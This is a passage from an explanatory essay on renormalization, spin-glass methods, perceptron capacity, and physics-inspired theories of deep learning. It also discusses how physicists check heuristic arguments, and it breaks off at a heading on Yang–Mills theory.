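In early QED calculations, individual corrections came out infinite, which was a more immediate problem than Dyson's divergence. The corrections included effects from arbitrarily short distances, and these added up without limit. In the 1940s physicists learned to ignore everything below some small distance, rewrite the result in terms of the electron's measured mass and charge, and then shrink that distance to zero, at which point the infinities cancelled. This procedure, called renormalization, gave excellent predictions but looked like a trick. Richard Feynman, who had helped to invent it, still called it a "dippy process" in 1985.

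Kenneth Wilson had by then given a physical explanation. He developed it in papers from 1971 and 1972, partly by studying phase transitions, as he recounts in his Nobel lecture, *The Renormalization Group and Critical Phenomena* (1982). His method averages over the smallest details of a system and finds the interactions between the parts that remain, then repeats this at larger and larger scales. The strengths of the interactions, called couplings, change at every step.

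For a chain of Ising spins we can do this exactly. Let K = J/kT be the coupling between neighbours. If we sum over both values of every second spin, the remaining spins form a chain with a new coupling K′, where

tanh K′ = (tanh K)²

Starting from K = 1, the coupling falls successively to 0.66, 0.35, 0.11 and 0.013. Any other finite starting value also shrinks towards zero. At large enough scales the spins therefore look independent, which again rules out a magnetic phase.

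On a square lattice we can remove every second spin in a chessboard pattern. The remaining spins then have couplings between neighbours, between diagonal neighbours and among groups of four, and the next step creates still more. This is another endless chain, so we need a closure. A common textbook version drops the four-spin coupling and adds the diagonal coupling to the one between neighbours, which gives

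K′ = (3/8) ln cosh(4K)

A coupling of K = 0.45 shrinks at each step and one of 0.55 grows, while K = 0.507 stays the same. This fixed point gives an estimate of kT = 1.97J for the critical temperature, compared with the exact value of 2.269J.

The fixed point also determines how fast correlations spread near the critical temperature. Each step shrinks all distances by a factor of √2 and multiplies the difference between K and 0.507 by about 1.45. If the width of the correlated regions grows like t^(−ν), where t is again the fractional distance from the critical temperature, then

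ν = ln √2 / ln 1.45 ≈ 0.93

The exact exponent is 1, and mean-field theory gives 1/2. This crude calculation does well because it accounts for correlations at every scale. But the result depends on the choice of closure. If we drop the diagonal coupling as well, the rule becomes K′ = ¼ ln cosh(4K), which is always smaller than K, and the phase transition disappears.

### Which details cease to matter

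A real magnet has very many couplings, but near the fixed point nearly all of them shrink as the length scale increases. Physicists call these couplings irrelevant. In the three-dimensional Ising model, even the slowest to shrink falls to about 0.56 of its previous size each time the length scale doubles, so after ten doublings only 0.3% of its effect remains. The difference from the critical temperature grows instead, so an experimenter has to tune the temperature but not the details of the atoms.

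This explains why very different materials share the same exponents, which is called universality. As *Bootstrapping the 3d Ising Stress Tensor* (2024) notes, the critical point of water, where liquid and vapour become indistinguishable, has the same exponents as a magnet whose spins point along a single axis. The microscopic differences between water and the magnet lie in the irrelevant couplings.

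Wilson's reasoning also explains why the trick in QED works. Unknown physics at very short distances affects larger scales almost entirely through the electron's mass and charge, which experiments measure. Its other effects fade, like the irrelevant couplings of a magnet. The infinities appeared because the calculations assumed that the theory holds at arbitrarily short distances. Wilson's account doesn't, however, make the series in α converge.

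To calculate exponents in three dimensions, Wilson and Michael Fisher used the fact that mean-field exponents are correct above four. They treated the dimension d as a continuous number and expanded in ε = 4 − d, a method that Wilson and Kogut (1974), in *The Renormalization Group and the ε Expansion*, explain in detail. The series now extends much further, as Shapoval, Honchar and colleagues (2026), in *Seven- and eight-loop critical exponents of the three-dimensional Ising model*, show. It begins

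1/ν = 2 − 0.333ε − 0.117ε² + 0.125ε³ − 0.307ε⁴ + 0.951ε⁵ − …

For three dimensions we set ε = 1. The first term alone gives the mean-field value, ν = 0.5. Adding one term at a time gives 0.6, 0.645, 0.597, 0.73 and 0.43. This series is asymptotic too, and ε = 1 is not small.

Physicists can still get an accurate answer because they know roughly how the coefficients grow. In Borel resummation, they divide the nth coefficient by approximately n!, sum the better-behaved series, and reverse the division with an integral. The table compares the results for ν and for η, which measures how much faster correlations decay with distance at the critical point than mean-field theory predicts.

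| Method, in three dimensions | ν | η |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-field theory | 0.5 | 0 |
| ε series, first order | 0.6 | 0 |
| ε series, resummed | 0.6293 ± 0.0007 | 0.03617 ± 0.00010 |
| Monte Carlo simulation | 0.62998 ± 0.00005 | 0.03628 ± 0.00004 |
| Conformal bootstrap | 0.6299710 ± 0.0000001 | 0.03629761 ± 0.00000005 |

The conformal bootstrap assumes that the critical system has certain symmetries, including looking the same at every magnification, and uses consistency conditions to rule out all but a tiny range of exponents. It is strong evidence because it doesn't follow couplings from scale to scale. Its values of ν and η imply that the magnetization should shrink like t^0.326 near the critical temperature, whereas mean-field theory predicts t^0.5.

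The resummed values are within half a percent of the bootstrap values, but their error bars are less reliable. Between the fifth and eighth orders, the estimated uncertainty in η roughly halved with each order. The estimate of η hardly changed from the sixth order on, and at the eighth order its error bar just misses the bootstrap value. Shapoval and colleagues suggest that the exact equations may contain terms near the fixed point that a power series approximates only very slowly. They also choose settings at which the answer changes little, which they suggest can make the error bar shrink faster than the error.

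## Physicists' methods for random systems and neural networks

In the Ising model all spins are alike, so one equation for the average spin describes the whole magnet, but in a neural network every weight is different. Physicists faced a similar difficulty in the 1970s with spin glasses, magnetic alloys in which some pairs of spins tend to align and others tend to point in opposite directions, in no regular pattern. They developed two methods for such systems, the replica trick and the cavity method, and later used both on neural networks.

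### The replica trick

David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick proposed a simplified spin glass in 1975. It has N spins of +1 or −1, and every pair of spins interacts:

E = −Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

Each coupling Jᵢⱼ is an independent draw from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1/N. A positive coupling favours agreement between spins i and j, and a negative coupling favours disagreement. If the couplings favour agreement between spins 1 and 2 and between 2 and 3, but disagreement between 1 and 3, no arrangement satisfies all three pairs. A large sample therefore has many competing low-energy arrangements.

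The energy and entropy follow from the partition function Z, the sum of e^(−E/T) over all arrangements, in units where Boltzmann's constant is 1. Physicists need the average of ln Z over the random couplings, because ln Z per spin is almost the same in every large sample. The average of Z itself is much easier to calculate, but rare samples can dominate it. If Z is e¹⁰ in 99 samples out of 100 and e¹⁰⁰ in the other, the average of ln Z is 10.9, while the logarithm of the average Z is 95.4.

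The replica trick replaces the logarithm with powers:

ln Z = limit of (Zʳ − 1)/r as r goes to 0

For Z = 2 and r = 0.01, (Zʳ − 1)/r is 0.696, close to ln 2, which is 0.693. When r is a whole number, Zʳ is the partition function of r copies of the system with the same couplings, called replicas. Averaging over Gaussian couplings is then straightforward, and the result depends only on how similar the replicas are. The overlap measures the similarity of replicas a and b as the average of sᵢᵃsᵢᵇ over all spins i. Two replicas that agree on 80% of their spins have an overlap of 0.6. Physicists work out the formula for whole numbers r, assume that it also holds for values between them, and let r go to zero.

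This works in simple cases. If ln Z is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the average of Zʳ is exp(rμ + r²σ²/2), and the limit gives μ, the correct average of ln Z. But values at whole numbers don't determine a function near zero. We could add sin(πr) to the average of Zʳ without changing it at any whole number, and the limit would go up by π.

### A negative entropy

Sherrington and Kirkpatrick assumed that every pair of replicas has the same overlap q, since the replicas are identical copies. This is the replica-symmetric solution, and it gives

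q = E[tanh²(√q z/T)]

where z is a standard Gaussian. Above T = 1 the only solution is q = 0. Below it q is positive, which means that each spin settles into a preferred direction, though the directions look random across the sample.

At zero temperature, the solution has an entropy of −1/(2π), or about −0.16 per spin. Entropy here is the logarithm of the number of available arrangements, which is at least one, so it can't be negative. Sherrington and Kirkpatrick knew this when they published, and Kirkpatrick (2014) recalls putting "warning labels" on that part of the result. The solution's energy of about −0.80 per spin was also wrong, but it took two years of simulations to show that it was too low by about 0.03.

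Their mistake was to assume that every pair of replicas has the same overlap. In 1978 Jairo de Almeida and David Thouless showed that this symmetric solution is unstable at low temperature, as Sherrington and Kirkpatrick recount in *50 years of spin glass theory* (2025). Giorgio Parisi then kept the replica trick but dropped the symmetry by sorting the replicas into blocks, with a higher overlap inside a block than between blocks. A single division into blocks raises the entropy at zero temperature from −0.16 to about −0.01, according to *The Sherrington-Kirkpatrick spin glass model in the presence of a random field* (2014). Parisi repeated the division within each block without end, which makes the entropy zero at zero temperature and positive above it, as *The Renormalization Group for Disordered Systems* (2013) explains.

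Physically, the blocks reflect how arrangements group together at low temperature. The arrangements fall into many separate groups, or valleys, and a sample rarely moves from one to another. Two arrangements from the same valley have a higher overlap than two from different valleys.

### Removing one spin

The cavity method leads to the same equation for q, and its assumptions are easier to see. Take one spin out of the system. The remaining spins have averages mᵢ, which cannot depend on the couplings of the spin that is missing. If we now put it back, it feels a total influence

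h = Σ Jᵢ mᵢ

The field h is a sum of many small independent terms, so it is Gaussian, and its variance is the average of mᵢ², which is q. If the neighbours fluctuate independently, the returning spin has average tanh(h/T). Since this spin is like any other, the average of tanh²(h/T) over h must also be q, which is the equation above.

Leaving the spin out at first avoids double counting its own influence. A spin pushes each neighbour a little, and the neighbour pushes back by an amount proportional to Jᵢ². These return pushes all have the same sign and are each of order 1/N, so the sum of N of them doesn't vanish in a large system. In a uniform magnet where every pair interacts with strength of order 1/N, the squares are of order 1/N² and the total is negligible. Ordinary mean-field theory is therefore exact there but fails in a spin glass. Bethe's approximation removed the same double counting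 from the Ising model.

Below T = 1 the neighbours aren't independent even with the spin removed, because they all depend on which valley the system occupies. Parisi's scheme amounts to presuming independence only within a valley. As with the multiples of 4 and 6, the solution is to condition on the common cause before presuming independence.

In 2001 Francesco Guerra found an exact expression for the error in the replica-symmetric formula. He gradually changed the spin glass into a system of separate spins with random influences and tracked ln Z. The replica-symmetric value of ln Z per spin is too high by 1/(4T²) times the average of (overlap − q)² along this path. The error comes entirely from fluctuations in the overlap, and since a square can't be negative, the formula gives an upper bound. In 2003 Guerra extended the method to prove a similar bound for Parisi's formula, and in 2006 Michel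 Talagrand proved that this bound is exact. *The SK model is Full-step Replica Symmetry Breaking at zero temperature* (Auffinger, 2017) confirmed that no finite number of divisions is enough at zero temperature.

### How much one neuron can memorize

The binary perceptron is a single artificial neuron with N weights, each +1 or −1. It has to give the right yes-or-no answer to M random patterns. If we reverse the signs of the patterns whose answer is no, this means the weighted sum of the inputs must be positive for every pattern. The capacity is the largest ratio M/N for which some choice of weights gets every pattern right.

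A short counting argument shows that the capacity is at most 1. Any choice of weights gets one random pattern right with probability 1/2, and all M with probability 2^(−M). There are 2ᴺ choices, so the expected number that get every pattern right is 2^(N−M), which goes to zero as N grows if M exceeds N by any fixed percentage. Elizabeth Gardner and Bernard Derrida found that the replica-symmetric answer is 4/π, or about 1.27, which exceeds this bound and so must be wrong.

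Krauth and Mézard (1989), in *Storage capacity of memory networks with binary couplings*, traced the error to the symmetric calculation's criterion for the limit, which is that the solutions have shrunk to a single point, with an overlap of 1. This criterion works for continuous weights, but networks with binary weights run out of solutions much earlier. The entropy reaches zero at about 0.83 patterns per weight, when typical solutions still have an overlap of 0.56 and so differ on 22% of their weights. Dividing the replicas into blocks once gives a consistent theory in which the capacity is 0.83.

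| Patterns per weight | What happens there |
|---|---|
| 0.833 | The symmetric entropy reaches zero |
| 1 | Limit from counting |
| 1.015 | The symmetric solution becomes unstable |
| 1.273 | Capacity according to the symmetric solution |

Testing the symmetric solution against small disturbances would not have exposed the problem, because the solution stays stable up to 1.015. Krauth and Mézard tried a second division into blocks and found nothing new, but they said only that their answer might be exact. Simulations of small systems at the time gave 0.75 ± 0.05, which Krauth and Mézard called marginally compatible with their answer.

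They also gave a geometric estimate. If the weights can lie anywhere on a sphere, the patterns leave a certain fraction of the sphere available. When this fraction falls below 2^(−N), we shouldn't expect any of the 2ᴺ binary choices of weights to lie in the available region. This happens at a density of about 0.85. *A note on the capacity of the binary perceptron* (Altschuler and Tikhomirov, 2024) turned the estimate into a proof that the capacity is at most 0.847. At that density, the available fraction is below e^(−0.6935N), which is smaller than 2^(−N) ≈ e^(−0.6931N).

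Proving the exact value was harder because the average number of solutions is misleading. At 0.9 patterns per weight and N = 1,000, the average is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, but for large N almost every set of patterns at this density has no solution. Rare sets raise the average because they have unusually many solutions, clustered around an unusual centre. In *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron* (2018), Jian Ding and Nike Sun dealt with this by first conditioning on an approximation to the centre, obtained from cavity-type equations, and then counting solutions around it.

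Ding and Sun proved that Krauth and Mézard's value is a lower bound for Gaussian patterns, provided that a certain function of one variable is negative except at two points, where its slope and curvature must also meet certain conditions. They showed only that the bound holds with positive probability, which others later raised to near certainty. Huang (2024), in *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron*, proved the matching upper bound, provided that a function of two variables is never positive. Ordinary numerical calculations supported both conditions but didn't prove them.

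Shmalo (2026), in *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron*, verified both with interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range guaranteed to contain it. Two AI systems, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's Codex, did most of the work. The capacity lies between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600, and the result also covers the yes-or-no patterns that Krauth and Mézard studied. The proof came 37 years after their ten-page paper. Montanari and Sen (2022), in *A Friendly Tutorial on Mean-Field Spin Glass Techniques for Non-Physicists*, claim that physicists' methods, used properly, give the right answer with far less work, and this is an extreme example.

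Krauth and Mézard's calculation also suggested that typical solutions lie far apart. Later physicists predicted, more specifically, that a typical solution has no other solution near it, and *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* (Gong and Li, 2026) proved this. For all but a tiny fraction of solutions, flipping any set of weights up to a fixed percentage of the total causes at least one pattern to be misclassified. About √N patterns are only barely classified correctly, so even a single flip is very likely to cause an error on one of them.

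However, training doesn't necessarily find a typical solution. Earlier work had found rare, dense clusters of solutions, and successful learning algorithms tend to end up in them. A theory of all the weights that fit the data may therefore describe trained networks badly, which is one reason physicists also study training itself.

### Why wide random networks are nearly Gaussian

Consider a network with one hidden layer of n neurons:

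f(x) = (1/√n) Σ aᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·x)

If we draw all the weights independently, f(x) is a sum of n independent terms, so by the central limit theorem its distribution approaches a Gaussian as n grows. The outputs for several inputs become jointly Gaussian, and we can calculate their covariances. In a deeper network each layer passes nearly Gaussian sums to the next, and the same conclusion holds.

These are averages over random weights for a fixed input. In a spin glass, such an average also describes almost every individual sample, because quantities like ln Z per spin hardly vary between samples. But the output of a random network varies from one draw of the weights to the next, so we can't work out what a particular network computes from the distribution of outputs.

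At finite width the distribution is not quite Gaussian. For the ReLU networks described earlier, whose weights have variance 2/n, we can calculate the fourth cumulant exactly. Given the activations in one layer, the sums entering the next are Gaussian, with a variance that depends on those activations. Each hidden layer multiplies this variance by a random factor with mean 1 and variance 5/n. With L hidden layers, the fourth cumulant of the output, divided by its squared variance, is

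3[(1 + 5/n)ᴸ − 1] ≈ 15L/n

| Hidden layers | Width 100 | Width 1,000 | Width 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.030 | 0.003 |
| 20 | 4.96 | 0.31 | 0.030 |

The ratio of depth to width controls the departure from a Gaussian. In a very deep network, small errors in each layer compound. Daniel Roberts, Sho Yaida and Boris Hanin used this idea to build a theory of deep networks in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2022). They start from the infinitely wide network and add corrections in powers of 1/n, where n is the width, much as physicists add successive corrections in quantum electrodynamics. The first correction describes how neurons in the same layer become statistically dependent and how training begins to change what the hidden neurons respond to.

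In an infinitely wide network, training doesn't change the individual neurons at all. Suppose the network's output f is the sum of n neurons' outputs divided by √n. If every neuron's output shifts by a small amount δ in a coordinated way, f changes by n × δ/√n = δ√n, so changing f by a fixed amount requires a δ of only about 1/√n. As n grows, the network fits its training data while each neuron stays almost exactly as it started. Theorists call this the lazy regime. The mathematics reduces to a form of linear regression, but in real networks the hidden neurons learn useful features, meaning that they come to respond to relevant patterns in the data.

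### Mean-field theories of feature learning

We can fix this by dividing the sum by n instead of √n. Coordinated changes of size δ now change f by only δ, so every neuron has to change substantially to change f substantially. Several groups found this limit for networks with one hidden layer in 2018, and others later extended it to deeper networks (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*). Starting from a different infinite network was more useful here than adding corrections to the lazy one, because those corrections inherit many of the lazy network's weaknesses.

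In the new limit, theorists track the distribution of neurons rather than each neuron. The distribution determines the network's output, the output's remaining error determines how each neuron changes, and those changes must reproduce the distribution. The average spin in a magnet must satisfy the same kind of consistency condition.

Simon and colleagues repeat an experiment by Chizat and others that shows both regimes in an ordinary finite network. A "teacher" network with three hidden neurons generates the correct answers, and a "student" network with 200 learns to imitate it from two-dimensional inputs. The student's output is

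f(x) = (α/200) Σ aᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·x)

With α = 30, small changes in the weights are enough to change the output, so the error falls while the weights barely move. With α = 0.1, the weights grow and cluster around the directions of the teacher's three neurons. As the theory predicts, the scale of the output determines whether the network learns features.

The same theory also shows how to adjust the learning rate, the size of each training step, as a network gets wider. Engineers can then tune the learning rate on a small model and use the result for a large one. In tests on transformers, the architecture behind language models, the best learning rate stayed nearly constant across widths after this adjustment. Simon and colleagues caution that the theory doesn't fully explain why this works so well at realistic widths.

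### Physics tools for interpretability

Dmitry Vaintrob and colleagues at Principles of Intelligence, a research organisation, argue that interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks produce their answers, should use mean-field theory directly. They reason that any interpretation compares the real network with an idealized model, and physicists have good methods for building such models and finding out where they apply. On this view, researchers can collect models case by case, without the universal formalism that ARC is looking for and that Vaintrob has criticized.

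They tested the cavity assumption on a network with two inputs. After training it, they trained 2,048 single neurons separately, each reacting only to the finished network's remaining error. The weights of these neurons formed the same clover-leaf pattern as the original network's weights, and a new network assembled from them performed about as well. When they used the wrong background, one closer to the lazy regime, the patterns didn't match. The problem is very simple, but the test showed directly that a neuron's behaviour depended on the other neurons only through their combined output.

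A harder example is addition on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2 if the clock has 12 hours. Networks trained on such problems sometimes memorize the examples first and only much later, quite suddenly, learn to solve new ones. Researchers call this grokking. Neel Nanda and others took apart a network that had done this and found that it used waves. An idealized version shows how that can work. Let θ = 2π/12, and suppose that each neuron has two random angles φ and ψ. For inputs a and b it computes

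[cos(θa + φ) + cos(θb + ψ)]²

and adds this to the score of each possible answer c, multiplied by cos(θc + φ + ψ). A single neuron's contribution is mostly noise. Averaged over many random angles, though, every term cancels except

½ cos(θ(a + b − c))

which is largest when c is the correct answer. For 9 + 5, the answer 2 scores 0.5, and its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.43.

Noa Rubin, Inbar Seroussi and Zohar Ringel derived wave-like neurons of this kind in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (2023), using a mean-field calculation of how the distribution of neurons depends on the amount of training data. With too little data, the weights stay close to Gaussian and the network memorizes. Beyond a threshold that the theory predicts, wave-like neurons appear and the network generalizes. Experiments on wide but finite networks agreed closely with the theory. The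 theory assumes an idealized form of training that samples from all the weights that fit the data well, so it predicts how much data a network needs to generalize but not when during training it will suddenly improve.

Mean-field theory works in these cases because each neuron responds to the combined effect of many others. In a large language model, a neuron may depend on a few particular neurons, as a spin on a square lattice depends on its four neighbours. Vaintrob and colleagues therefore also want to adapt renormalization to neural networks, so that they can separate the details that affect behaviour from those that average out. They haven't yet shown that this works for large models.

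### Is a theory of deep learning forming?

Simon and colleagues argue that a scientific theory of deep learning, which they call learning mechanics, is already taking shape and that these results are part of it. Besides solvable models and infinite limits, they cite simple laws that hold across many networks, a growing understanding of training settings such as the learning rate, and similarities between networks trained in different ways.

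One of these laws concerns the curvature of the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. If the loss is ½λw² for a single weight w, then λ is its curvature, and a training step with learning rate η changes w to (1 − ηλ)w. The steps shrink w when λ is below 2/η, but overshoot the minimum by more each time when λ is above it. In real networks trained on all their data at once, the largest curvature typically rises to about 2/η and then stays there. Theorists can explain why it stops rising and predict the path of the weights closely, but they have no quantitative explanation of why it rises.

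Sceptics answer that theory still follows practice. Engineers found most of their methods by trial and error, and the networks that theorists can solve are far simpler than the ones people use. Simon and colleagues concede much of this. For example, the error of large models falls as a power of their size, data and computing budget, but nobody can reliably predict the exponents in advance. Much of the field also assumes that a real network approximates an infinite one, but Simon and colleagues say no one has yet made this claim precise or proved it.

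Learning mechanics aims to predict averages over many weights and inputs. This is a further problem for alignment, because a network that behaves dangerously on one input in a billion would have almost exactly the same averages as one that never does.

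## How physicists judge arguments they cannot prove

Physicists can seldom prove that an approximation is valid, so they test its answer in other ways. For example, Sherrington and Kirkpatrick knew their spin-glass solution was wrong because it gave a negative entropy, years before anyone found the correct one. Most of these tests are simple, and all of them can miss errors.

### Five ways to check an answer

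A physicist often starts by estimating the effect of what an argument left out. The textbook period of a pendulum is 2π√(L/g), where L is its length and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The formula assumes a small swing. For a swing of θ radians to each side, the largest correction lengthens the period by a fraction θ²/16. At 20 degrees that is 0.76%, and the next correction is about 0.005%.

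Some effects never show up in such corrections. In a superconductor, a weak attraction of strength λ binds electrons into pairs, with a binding energy proportional to e^(−1/λ). Every term is zero when this function is expanded in powers of λ, so a physicist who kept adding corrections in λ would never discover superconductivity. At λ = 0.3 the factor is 0.036, which is large enough to matter.

Known limiting cases provide another test, and sometimes they suggest the answer. By late 1900 physicists knew how the brightness of a hot body depends on frequency at both ends of the spectrum. If x is the frequency divided by the temperature, in suitable units, the brightness follows x² for small x and x³e^(−x) for large x. Max Planck joined the two with the formula x³/(eˣ − 1), which fitted the measurements closely. The limits alone don't determine the formula, because (x² + x³)e^(−x) has the same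 limits but is up to 30% too high in between.

Physicists can quickly check an argument for symmetry and positivity. In quantum electrodynamics, a symmetry keeps the photon massless, but if we impose a maximum energy on the corrections to its mass in the simplest way, the photon appears to gain a large mass. This cutoff breaks the symmetry, so the mass is an artefact. Probabilities must lie between 0 and 1. In Enrico Fermi's theory of radioactive decay, the chance that two particles interact grows with energy and passes its maximum possible value near 600 GeV (billion electronvolts, a unit of particle energy and mass), so the theory had to fail somewhere below that energy. In 1983, experimenters at CERN found the particle missing from the theory, the W boson, with a mass of about 80 GeV.

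Around 1910 Jean Perrin persuaded most of the remaining sceptics that atoms exist by comparing independent estimates of Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of gas. The jiggling of tiny grains in water, the blue of the sky, radioactivity and several other phenomena gave values between 6.0 and 7.5 × 10²³, close to the modern value of 6.02 × 10²³. Without atoms, there would be no reason for these different calculations to agree. But agreement is weak evidence when the derivations share an assumption. In their simplest forms, the replica trick and the cavity method agree about spin glasses, but at low temperature both leave out the separate valleys in the energy landscape.

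Experiment is the strongest check because it tests both the starting equations and the approximations made afterwards, whereas a simulation of those equations tests only the approximations. In 2008 Stephan Dürr and colleagues simulated the theory of quarks and obtained a mass of 0.936 GeV for the proton and neutron, with an uncertainty of about 0.033 GeV, compared with a measured value of 0.939 GeV.

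Physicists often combine these checks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) describes a formula that GPT-5.2 proposed for an interaction among gluons, the carriers of the strong nuclear force. Many physicists had expected this interaction not to occur, but the usual argument against it fails when the particles' motions line up in a special way. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI Scientist Spots What Physicists Missed in Gluon Scattering*, the formula passed all the consistency checks, including a known limit in which the energy of one gluon goes to zero. An internal OpenAI model also proved the formula.

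### Rules and judgment

Parts of this list could become rules for a program, which can check units and symmetries, flag a negative probability and calculate the first omitted term. But someone has to choose which quantity to expand in and which limits to test. Mean-field theory fails close enough to the critical point of a three-dimensional magnet, even when every spin has many neighbours and the theory looks safe. To decide whether two derivations are independent, a physicist has to know what each one assumes.

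Physicists mostly learn to make these choices by doing calculations. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin says in Understanding AI's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that after enough "mechanical grinding through problems" one picks up the concepts behind them. Daniel Harlow of MIT says that by the time he has a calculation to do, he is about 95% done.

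Machines can now acquire some of this skill too. Suvrat Raju and a colleague collected 50 unpublished problems, each about a day's work for a leading physicist. GPT-6 Astra answered 49 correctly, and where its answers differed from the official ones, the humans had usually made subtle errors. But Astra's skill is stored in its weights, and nobody has written it out as rules that someone else could follow.

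### Right for the wrong reasons

An answer can pass all these checks even when the steps behind it are wrong. The best-known example concerns a polymer, a long chain molecule made of N links. If the links pointed in independent directions, the chain would follow a random walk and its size R would grow as N^(1/2). But two links can't occupy the same place, so a real chain in a good solvent swells and R grows as N^ν, with ν = 0.5876 in simulations.

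Paul Flory estimated this exponent in 1949 by balancing two costs. Stretching a random chain to size R costs about R²/N, because few arrangements are that long. If the links are spread independently through a volume R³, about N²/R³ pairs of them touch, and each contact costs energy. The first cost favours a small chain and the second a large one, and their total is lowest when they are about equal:

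R²/N ≈ N²/R³, so R⁵ ≈ N³ and ν = 3/5

This is only 2% too high. In d dimensions the same argument gives 3/(d + 2). That formula is correct in one dimension, where a chain that can't overlap must be straight, and in four dimensions, where ν is 1/2. In two dimensions it gives 3/4, which Bernard Nienhuis later derived by a different method.

Both terms in Flory's free energy are far too large. Real links avoid each other, so far fewer pairs touch than if the links were placed independently, and a swollen chain is easier to stretch than a random one. For a chain of 100,000 links, each term is about 10 in units of the thermal energy, when it should be around 1.

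We can correct one term at a time if we borrow the true value of ν. The stretching term becomes R²/N^1.175. Work on solutions of overlapping polymers shows that the energy per unit volume grows as the 2.31 power of the concentration, not as its square, so the repulsion term changes from N²/R³ to N^2.31/R^3.93.

| Repulsion | Stretching | Exponent ν |
|---|---|---|
| Flory's | Flory's | 0.600 |
| Corrected | Flory's | 0.558 |
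| Flory's | Corrected | 0.635 |
| Corrected | Corrected | 0.588 |

Correcting the repulsion alone more than doubles the error, and correcting the stretching alone nearly quadruples it. The last row is circular, since both corrections already contain the right answer, but the middle rows show how much each error contributes. Pierre-Gilles de Gennes noted in *Scaling Concepts in Polymer Physics* (1979) that people who tried to improve one of Flory's terms got worse results. So a step in a heuristic estimate may be wrong even if a more careful version of it makes the estimate less accurate.

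### When a cancellation needs a reason

Flory was lucky that his errors cancelled. Particle physicists have a rule, called naturalness, against relying on this kind of luck. It says that if large and apparently unrelated numbers cancel almost exactly, there should be a reason. ARC's no-coincidence principle is a similar rule for mathematics.

The rule's best success involved short-lived particles called kaons. Two kinds of neutral kaon differ in mass by only 7 parts in 10¹⁵. When physicists calculated this difference using the three quarks known in the early 1970s, the result grew with the square of the highest energy they included, and it matched experiment only if they left out energies above about 2 GeV. Either the contributions from higher energies cancelled by accident, or something new appeared at around 2 GeV.

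Sheldon Glashow, John Iliopoulos and Luciano Maiani had already proposed a fourth quark, called charm, whose contribution has the opposite sign to the up quark's. If the two quarks had the same mass, their contributions would cancel exactly. The remainder therefore depends on the charm quark's mass, and in 1974 Mary Gaillard and Benjamin Lee used the measured difference to estimate that mass at about 1.5 GeV. That November, two teams announced a particle of 3.1 GeV, which turned out to consist of a charm quark and its antiquark. This impressive prediction needed more than naturalness, since it also relied on a specific model with one important unknown and a measurement that determined it.

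The Higgs boson seemed to pose the same problem. Quantum corrections shift the square of its mass by roughly 0.05E², where E is the highest energy at which the current theory holds. If E is 550 GeV, the correction is about equal to the measured value, (125 GeV)². If E is 10,000 GeV, the correction is more than 300 times as large, and something else has to cancel nearly all of it. Many physicists expected supersymmetry to do this by giving every known particle a heavier partner whose corrections have the opposite sign. Experiments at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) found the Higgs boson in 2012 but have found no partners, and in simple models they have ruled out gluon partners lighter than about 2,000 GeV.

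Some physicists still think the cancellation has a reason and that they looked for it in the wrong place. The partners may be somewhat too heavy for the LHC to produce, which would leave a cancellation of one part in a few hundred. In other proposals, events in the early universe drove the Higgs mass down, or the mass varies between regions of a much larger universe and complex atoms can form only where it is small.

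Sabine Hossenfelder and other critics reply that the cancellation needs no explanation. To call a value unlikely, we need a probability distribution for the constants of nature, but we have only one set of constants to observe. Experiments also measure only the sum, not the large terms that supposedly cancel. The energy of empty space supports the critics, since known particles should contribute more than 10³⁰ times the measured value and there is no accepted explanation for the cancellation.

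The LHC's results are good evidence against using naturalness to predict where new particles will appear, but they can't rule out an explanation for the Higgs mass, because naturalness doesn't specify what form that explanation must take.

### Does physics need rigour?

Experiment can expose a bad argument in physics even if nobody finds the faulty step, but mathematicians usually can't check their arguments this way. In the 1980s physicists, notably Edward Witten, began to produce striking mathematical results without full proofs. Jaffe and Quinn (1993), in *Theoretical mathematics*, accepted that physicists can work without proof because "contact with reality can be left to experiment", but argued that mathematicians need proof to provide that contact. They warned that a field can fill up with claims nobody can rely on, as Italian algebraic geometry had in the early twentieth century. They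 wanted authors to label unproved results clearly and leave a major share of the credit for whoever proves them.

In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, William Thurston objected to placing all mathematics on one scale from speculation to rigour. He thought the aim was human understanding, which rigorous proofs could fail to provide. As a young man he had proved so many theorems about foliations, ways of slicing a space into layers, that other mathematicians left the subject. His papers had conveyed his results but not how he thought. In *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"*, Michael Atiyah argued that new ideas need room to be dubious at first. Another contributor said that "theoretical mathematics" already exists and is called applied mathematics. Jaffe and Quinn replied in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that they had not been addressing physicists doing physics,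 and that a style that harms mathematics may be entirely appropriate there.

In *Is Mathematical Rigor Necessary in Physics?* (2003), the philosopher Kevin Davey argues that physicists may use ill-defined concepts if they restrict what they infer from them. The delta function is a standard example. It represents a kick so brief that its duration doesn't matter. It is zero except at one instant, yet its integral is 1, and no ordinary function has both properties. It can be pictured as a rectangle of width w and height 1/w, with w very small. The area is 1 for every w, so integrating the delta function is safe. But the integral of its square is 1/w, which depends on the duration we meant to ignore, so physicists avoid squaring it. Laurent Schwartz defined the delta function rigorously in the 1940s, and his theory allows much the same steps as physicists do.

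If Davey is right, whether a step is safe depends partly on what the symbols stand for. That would make it hard to write one set of rules for all heuristic arguments.

Philosophers also disagree about whether quantum field theory needs better foundations. Doreen Fraser argues that philosophers should study versions with precise axioms, because the usual version ignores everything below some small distance and so doesn't fully combine quantum mechanics with special relativity. David Wallace replies that renormalization explains why those small distances hardly affect what we measure. When they debated this, around 2010, nobody had constructed an interacting four-dimensional theory that satisfied the axioms. Jaffe and Witten had described this gap a decade earlier in *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*.

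### Yang–Mills theory before and after a proof

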